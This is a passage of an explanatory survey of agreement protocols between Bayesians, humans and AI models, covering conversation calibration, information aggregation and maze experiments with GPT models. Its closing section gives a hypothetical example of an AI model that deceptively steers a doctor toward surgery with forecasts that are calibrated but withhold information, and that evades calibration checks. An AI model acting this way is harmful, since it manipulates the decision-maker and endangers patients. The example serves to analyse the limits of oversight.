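### A single conversation between Bayesians

The classical agreement theorems concern a single conversation between two Bayesians with a correct common prior, who need no record of past days. Collina and colleagues recover such theorems from their own by first showing that Bayesians are conversation-calibrated, then turning a guarantee about most days into one about a single day's conversation.

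For the first step, suppose that each day's case is drawn independently from a prior the doctor knows, and that she always announces her posterior mean. In round k, given everything she has seen, she puts the chance that a tumour is malignant at 30%. If we discard the true outcome and draw a new one with a 30% chance of "malignant", the statistics of the record don't change, because 30% of the cases in which she would have this information are malignant. In general, if we draw a pair (A, B) and replace B with a fresh draw from the distribution of B given A, the new pair has the same distribution as the old one. Here A is everything the doctor has seen and B is the outcome.

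In the imagined version, her forecast is the true mean of an outcome that has not yet been drawn. Each of her errors therefore has mean zero whatever has happened before, like winnings in a fair game. The other party's last message and her own answer are both fixed before the new draw, so the errors also have mean zero within any group of days defined by those two messages. By Azuma's inequality, a standard bound for fair games, the total error in a group over T days is very unlikely to be much larger than √T. This bound directly gives decision conversation calibration.

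Numerical forecasts need an extra step because a Bayesian may never announce exactly the same number twice. Collina and colleagues therefore sort her forecasts into m buckets. Moving each forecast to the average outcome in its bucket changes the forecasts by a total of at most T/m from the width of the buckets, plus a term of order m√T from the errors within them. Choosing m of order T^(1/4) minimizes this bound and gives a distance to calibration of order T^(3/4). This is worse than the √T of Almost-One-Step-Ahead, but the error per day still shrinks to zero as T grows.

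None of this depends on how the other party behaves, as long as the doctor knows how that party produces its messages. A Bayesian doctor could talk to a model that runs Converse, and the two would still agree quickly on most days. But they would have no guarantee for a single day, because the model's replies change as its record grows.

The second step requires both parties to be Bayesian. If they went on after today's case to discuss an endless series of new cases from the same prior, then by the theorems for many days, at most a share δ of these conversations would exceed the bound. Because both already know the prior, they would learn nothing from earlier days that helps with later ones, so every conversation has the same probability of exceeding the bound. That probability is therefore at most δ. The later conversations don't have to take place, since today's doesn't depend on them.

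The resulting bounds in Theorem 6.7 are 3d/(ε²δ) rounds for lists of d numbers and 3/(2εδ) + 1 rounds for actions. The factor of 3 comes from setting aside two-thirds of δ in case either party's record is badly calibrated. This amount can shrink to zero as the imagined series grows. The gains per round then give bounds of about d/(ε²δ) for numbers and, with the amended stopping rule, 1/(εδ) + 1 for actions.

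Aaronson had already proved this bound for a single number. The bounds for lists and for actions are new, though the bound for lists is a modest step, since one can add up his argument over the coordinates. The bound for actions is more of an advance. Economists had already studied Bayesians who see only each other's actions, but mostly to find out whether they would eventually agree exactly. Here they agree approximately within a number of rounds that depends only on ε and δ.

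### The bounds compared

The table's limits on rounds follow from the gains per round with perfect calibration and leave out the one extra round at the start. If imperfect calibration halves each gain, the limits double. The numbers of days leave out constants and logarithms, which can raise them by several orders of magnitude. The examples use ten coordinates or outcomes, five actions, three parties and L = 1.

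| Setting | Limit on rounds | Rounds at ε = δ = 0.1 | Order of days needed | Days at ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number, two parties | 1/(ε²δ) | 1,000 | 1/(ε⁶δ³) | 10⁹ |
| d numbers, two parties | d/(ε²δ) | 10,000 | d³/(ε⁶δ³) | 10¹² |
| Actions, two parties | 1/(εδ) | 100 | L²d³\|A\|⁵/(ε²δ²) | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| One number, n parties | 4n²/(ε²δ) | 36,000 | n⁶/(ε¹²δ⁶) | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| One number, two Bayesians | 1/(ε²δ) | 1,000 | one conversation | 1 |
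| d numbers, two Bayesians | d/(ε²δ) | 10,000 | one conversation | 1 |
| Actions, two Bayesians | 1/(εδ) | 100 | one conversation | 1 |

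## What have later theory and experiments shown about this kind of agreement?

Two parties can agree immediately and still miss an answer they could have found together. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a separate fair coin flip (0 or 1) and have to predict the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Alice can't infer anything about the XOR from her bit, so she predicts 1/2. Bob predicts 1/2 for the same reason, and the conversation ends in round 2 with a squared error of 0.25. If they had shown each other their bits, the error would have been zero.

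Both parties are perfect Bayesians and conversation-calibrated, so the 2024 theorem guarantees that they agree quickly. It doesn't guarantee information aggregation, where the prediction they agree on is as good as one made from their pooled information. In *Collaborative Prediction* (released in April 2025 and published at the SODA conference in 2026), Collina and colleagues find conditions under which agreement does lead to aggregation.

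### When does agreement pool information?

Sometimes talking does lead to the right answer. Suppose two coins are tossed. Alice sees the first, and Bob learns only the total number of heads. Both want to predict whether the second is heads. Alice starts by saying 1/2. If there were no heads or two, Bob knows the answer. If there was one, he says 1/2. Alice can then infer that exactly one coin is heads, and since she has seen the first, she knows the second.

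Under the 2024 stopping rule she never gets the chance, because two consecutive predictions of 1/2 already count as agreement. In *Collaborative Prediction*, the parties instead talk for a fixed number of rounds, K, each day.

Collina and colleagues use a version of this example to show that the parties need to converse. When both opening predictions are 1/2, they give no information about the outcome. This happens on half the days, so any formula that only combines the opening predictions has a mean squared error of at least 0.125. Alice's second message reduces the error to zero.

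Their first condition, no conversation swap regret, forces Alice to use her coin in round 3. Fix a class of prediction rules that use only her own observations, such as linear functions of them. She has no conversation swap regret if, for each round k in which she speaks, all values v and v′, and every rule h in the class,

Σ (v − yᵗ)² ≤ Σ (h(xᵗ) − yᵗ)²,

where xᵗ is what she observes on day t, and both sums run over the days on which Bob said v′ in round k − 1 and she then said v. If the class contains only constants, this is conversation calibration again. With linear functions it demands more. On the days when Bob says 1/2, the rule "1 minus my coin" (counting heads as 1) is always right, so Alice cannot meet the condition by repeating 1/2. Converse, which ignores the features of the case after round 1, would let her repeat it. Collina and colleagues show how to build a party that meets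 the stronger condition from any standard online learning algorithm for the class, so each side has to learn only from its own data.

The weak learning condition concerns the problem instead of the parties. It compares three classes of rules: those that use Alice's observations, those that use Bob's, and pooled rules that use both. On any distribution of cases, if a pooled rule beats the best constant prediction by γ, then some rule of Alice's or Bob's alone must beat that constant by at least w(γ), where w(γ) is positive whenever γ is. XOR fails this condition because the pooled rule gains 0.25 and neither party can gain anything alone.

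Linear functions pass if their coefficients are bounded. A pooled linear function is the sum of a linear function of Alice's observations and a linear function of Bob's. If the sum beats the best constant by γ, its covariance with the outcome is at least γ/2, so one of the two parts has covariance at least γ/4. That part, suitably scaled, beats the constant by order γ².

If neither party can improve on 0.7 with a rule of their own over all the days on which they settle on 0.7, then by weak learning no pooled rule can improve on it either. The same holds at every other value, so the agreed predictions are at least as accurate as the best pooled rule. Agreement matters because each party's condition covers only that party's own predictions. Once Alice's and Bob's sequences of predictions nearly coincide, each satisfies both conditions, up to a small error. The 2024 theorem guarantees a round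 in which this happens, and later rounds do not raise the error again.

Bayesians with a correct common prior have no conversation swap regret on average, relative to any function class. So whatever the prior, their predictions after K rounds are at least as accurate as the best linear function of the pooled observations, up to an error of order K^(−1/6). Collina and colleagues know of no earlier aggregation theorem that holds for every prior. In 2023, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner showed that agreement implies full aggregation if the parties' information is substitutable, meaning that what Bob knows adds less once Alice's information is available. The coin example violates that assumption because Alice's coin is uninformative by itself but decisive after Bob has spoken.

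The guarantee for Bayesians improves slowly with more rounds, since halving the excess error takes 64 times as many. It can also be trivial, as it is for XOR, where the best linear function is the constant 1/2, which the parties match without learning anything.

Collina and colleagues prove that their argument needs both conditions. Whenever three classes fail the weak learning condition, some sequence of predictions satisfies both parties but does worse than a pooled rule. It is also not enough for each party to do as well overall as its best single rule, even when all the rules are linear.

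They also give a simpler version for cases drawn from one fixed distribution. The parties train together on past records, then exchange predictions about new cases without waiting for the outcomes. This would suit a hospital predicting five-year survival, if its new patients resemble its old ones.

### Quick agreement and poor decisions

Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, question whether parties should aim for agreement. In their model, Alice and Bob each make one of n possible observations, drawn from a joint distribution that everyone knows. They send messages, a bystander called Charlie picks one of m actions, and all three get the same payoff. The game's communication complexity, c, is the smallest number of bits a protocol needs to reach a given target payoff.

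One of their games generalises XOR. Alice and Bob each get a random number from 0 to 1,023, and Charlie has to name the remainder when their sum is divided by 1,024. The payoff for a correct answer is 1 if the answer is 0 and slightly less than 1 otherwise. Alice considers every remainder equally likely, so 0 looks slightly better to her than any other answer, and Bob reasons the same way. They agree immediately, and exchanging more actions doesn't change their minds. The expected payoff is about 0.001, but Charlie could have achieved almost 1 with 10 bits from each of them. In general, agreement may secure as little as 2^(−c/2) of the achievable payoff.

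A second game shows that agreement can be misleading long before it is final. Alice and Bob receive numbers from 1 to n that are either equal or one apart, and Charlie has to say which. Each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each unequal pair. A player with any number other than 1 or n knows that an unequal partner could be one higher or one lower, so the chance of a match is 1.5/3.5, or 43%, and the player recommends "different". A player with 1 or n has only one possible unequal partner, so the chance is 60% and the player recommends "equal". The first exchange reveals only whether either player has 1 or n. If neither does, they rule out those numbers, and the same reasoning applies next to 2 and n − 1.

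Bedaywi and colleagues call an agreement lasting if, given the conversation so far, nobody's recommendation would change, whatever they might have observed. In this game, reaching lasting agreement takes a number of steps proportional to n on average. Until then, the parties usually agree on "different", which is right only about 57% of the time. If each had instead said whether their number was odd or even, Charlie would have known the answer after two bits.

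These results are consistent with the 2024 theorem, whose bound applies to the first agreement, but they show that the first agreement may be of little use. The weak learning condition in *Collaborative Prediction* excludes both games, but Bedaywi and colleagues prove that a version of this condition for their games guarantees that a short, good protocol exists. They prefer to assume directly that such a protocol exists and look for an efficient way to find one as good.

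Their method groups observations. An algorithm computes a modest number of sets of observations, chosen so that replacing each payoff by its average within the resulting groups hardly affects what any short protocol can earn. Alice then sends one bit per set, saying whether her observation belongs to it, and Bob does the same. Charlie takes the action that is best on average given these bits. To come within δ of the target payoff, the parties need on the order of

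2^c × min(m, 2^c)/δ² bits,

however large n is. For the game with neighbouring numbers, that is about 800 bits at δ = 0.1, leaving out constants, compared with two for the best protocol. Some such exponential cost seems unavoidable. Unless P = NP, any efficient method that guarantees perfect decisions must sometimes send a number of bits of order 2^c.

Alice and Bob do not have to respond to each other here, whereas Collina and colleagues proved interaction necessary. The results differ because the protocols allow different messages. In the coin example, Alice could report her coin directly, but if she can send only predictions, she has to wait until Bob's answer gives her something to predict.

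Bedaywi and colleagues note that the two sets of results are partly incomparable. Their own method competes with the best possible action, and its running time depends on the number of observations and actions. Collina and colleagues instead compete with the best rule in a class, with a running time that depends on how easy the class is to learn. This difference is decisive for a doctor and a model, because thirty yes-or-no symptoms give about a billion possible observations, and the method of Bedaywi and colleagues needs the joint distribution written out in full. It also assumes a common prior, an assumption the 2024 paper had removed. Their examples are a strong argument against treating agreement as evidence of a good decision, but *Collaborative Prediction* is closer to something a hospital could use.

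### Many objectives and many agents

Other work applies agreement theory to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people want. Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) presents a game-theoretic framework that generalises earlier approaches to alignment. The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, defines the task as getting N agents, some of them human, to within ε of each other on M objectives with probability at least 1 − δ.

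Most of the theorems above give upper bounds on how much conversation is needed to reach agreement. Nayebi proves a lower bound, showing that with enough objectives or agents, agreement requires communication that no amount of computing power or rationality can avoid. Replacing Bayesian updating with calibration makes each message easier to compute but cannot remove this requirement. The bounds in the 2024 paper already grow with the number of coordinates and parties, and Nayebi's result suggests that better proofs will not eliminate all of that growth.

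### Should AI agents exchange probabilities or actions?

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026), an experimental study whose coauthors include Collina, Goel and Roth, compares AI agents that exchange probabilities with agents that exchange only their preferred action.

They begin with a puzzle they call chained parity. In its three-bit version, each bit is +1 or −1. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, Bob sees b₂, and the probability that action 1 is correct is

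0.5 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. Alice doesn't know b₂, so the last two terms average out and she says 0.70. Bob infers b₁ from her number and says 0.55. Alice infers b₂ from his and says 0.45, which is correct, so action 0 is the better choice. If they exchange only actions, Alice first says "1". Bob's estimate is 0.55, so he also says "1". He would have said the same if b₂ were +1, so Alice cannot infer b₂, and they stay with action 1 indefinitely. Over all combinations of bits, exchanging only actions leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time. Small neural networks that Shi and colleagues trained on a five-round version behaved as the theory predicts.

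In the 2024 paper, exchanging actions has the faster bound, of order 1/(εδ) rounds instead of 1/(ε²δ). In chained parity, agents who exchange actions agree quickly, in round 2, because their messages carry so little information that they have little to disagree about. The faster bound is therefore not a reason to prefer exchanging actions when the quality of the final decision matters.

Stated probabilities help only if the listener can trust them. An agent might move its estimate toward the previous speaker's, saying 0.65 after hearing 0.70 when its own evidence supports 0.55. A record of past conversations can correct this, because when 0.65 follows 0.70, the outcome is 1 only 55% of the time. Shi and colleagues train a small network to make such corrections from the agent's stated probabilities and the previous message, which amounts to enforcing conversation calibration from outside the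 agent.

Shi and colleagues tested this on a 6 × 6 maze task that Davidson and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each of the two agents has a map that hides half the cells, and together the maps show the whole maze. The agents discuss each move, and a run succeeds only if every move along the path is correct. The tests used four OpenAI models as agents: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Shi and colleagues trained the correction on 100 mazes and tested it on 30 others, with 10 runs each.

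When the models were asked for probabilities instead of actions, success was slightly higher for GPT-4.1-mini and about the same or lower for three other models. Once the probabilities were corrected, every model's mean success rate after four rounds was at least double its rate with uncorrected probabilities.

Part of this gain arises because the path runs from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaces any prediction favouring up or left with a 50% chance each of down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better after several rounds, which is stronger evidence that the models used the finer information in the probabilities.

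Sending more text did not help. When GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5.4-nano agents received each other's full responses, almost every run failed, although GPT-5.4-nano solves over 85% of the mazes when it sees the whole map. Even with correction, the language models did far worse than small networks trained on the mazes. The experiment supports sending calibrated messages rather than raw ones, but it used only 30 similar mazes and mostly small models, so it is limited evidence about collaboration in general.

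### Would people meet the conditions?

Shi and colleagues tested no people, and *Collaborative Prediction* reports no experiments. Whether doctors are conversation-calibrated has to be tested empirically, and the test is easier with actions than with numbers. If a doctor sees 5,000 patients a year, chooses between two treatments, and her cases spread evenly over the four pairs of actions in round 2, each pair has 1,250 cases. That is enough to measure a bias in her forecasts to within about three percentage points. With ten buckets for the model's number and ten for hers, each pair has only 50 cases, and the margin grows to about 14 points.

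Software could correct the doctor's stated numbers, as Shi and colleagues do for language models, and pass the corrected numbers on, so she would not have to calibrate herself. This works if she is consistently overconfident or leans towards the model's numbers. But if she only repeats the model's numbers, her own observations never enter the conversation and no correction can recover them.

Work on human-AI teams has taken up the protocols with other goals. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) studies prediction sets, such as a shortlist of diagnoses. A good shortlist should add correct diagnoses that the doctor missed without dropping correct ones she already had. The paper describes agreement protocols as complementary to this aim, since it is not obvious how to turn an agreed belief into such a list. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*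 (2026) keeps the multi-round conversation but lets users set rules for the collaboration, and gives an algorithm that provably enforces them over a series of conversations.

The assumption that participants are honest is harder to defend, and Collina and colleagues acknowledge that a capable AI might deceptively steer the outcome towards its own goals. Calibration alone does not prevent this. In the earlier tumour example, operating always has a utility of 0.6 and is the better choice when the chance of malignancy is above 40%. Suppose 30 of 100 tumours are malignant, and the model can identify them perfectly but favours surgery. It announces 0% for 27 of the benign tumours and 41% for the other 73. The model is calibrated, since 30 of those 73 are malignant.

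A doctor with no information of her own would operate on all 73. She would get an average utility of 0.71, barely above the 0.70 from ignoring the model and always waiting, and well below the 0.88 from an honest model. The stronger condition of no conversation swap regret rules out the model's strategy, because the model could have used its observations to predict far better than a flat 41%. But the doctor can check calibration from the record of forecasts and outcomes, whereas checking for swap regret requires access to the model's observations.
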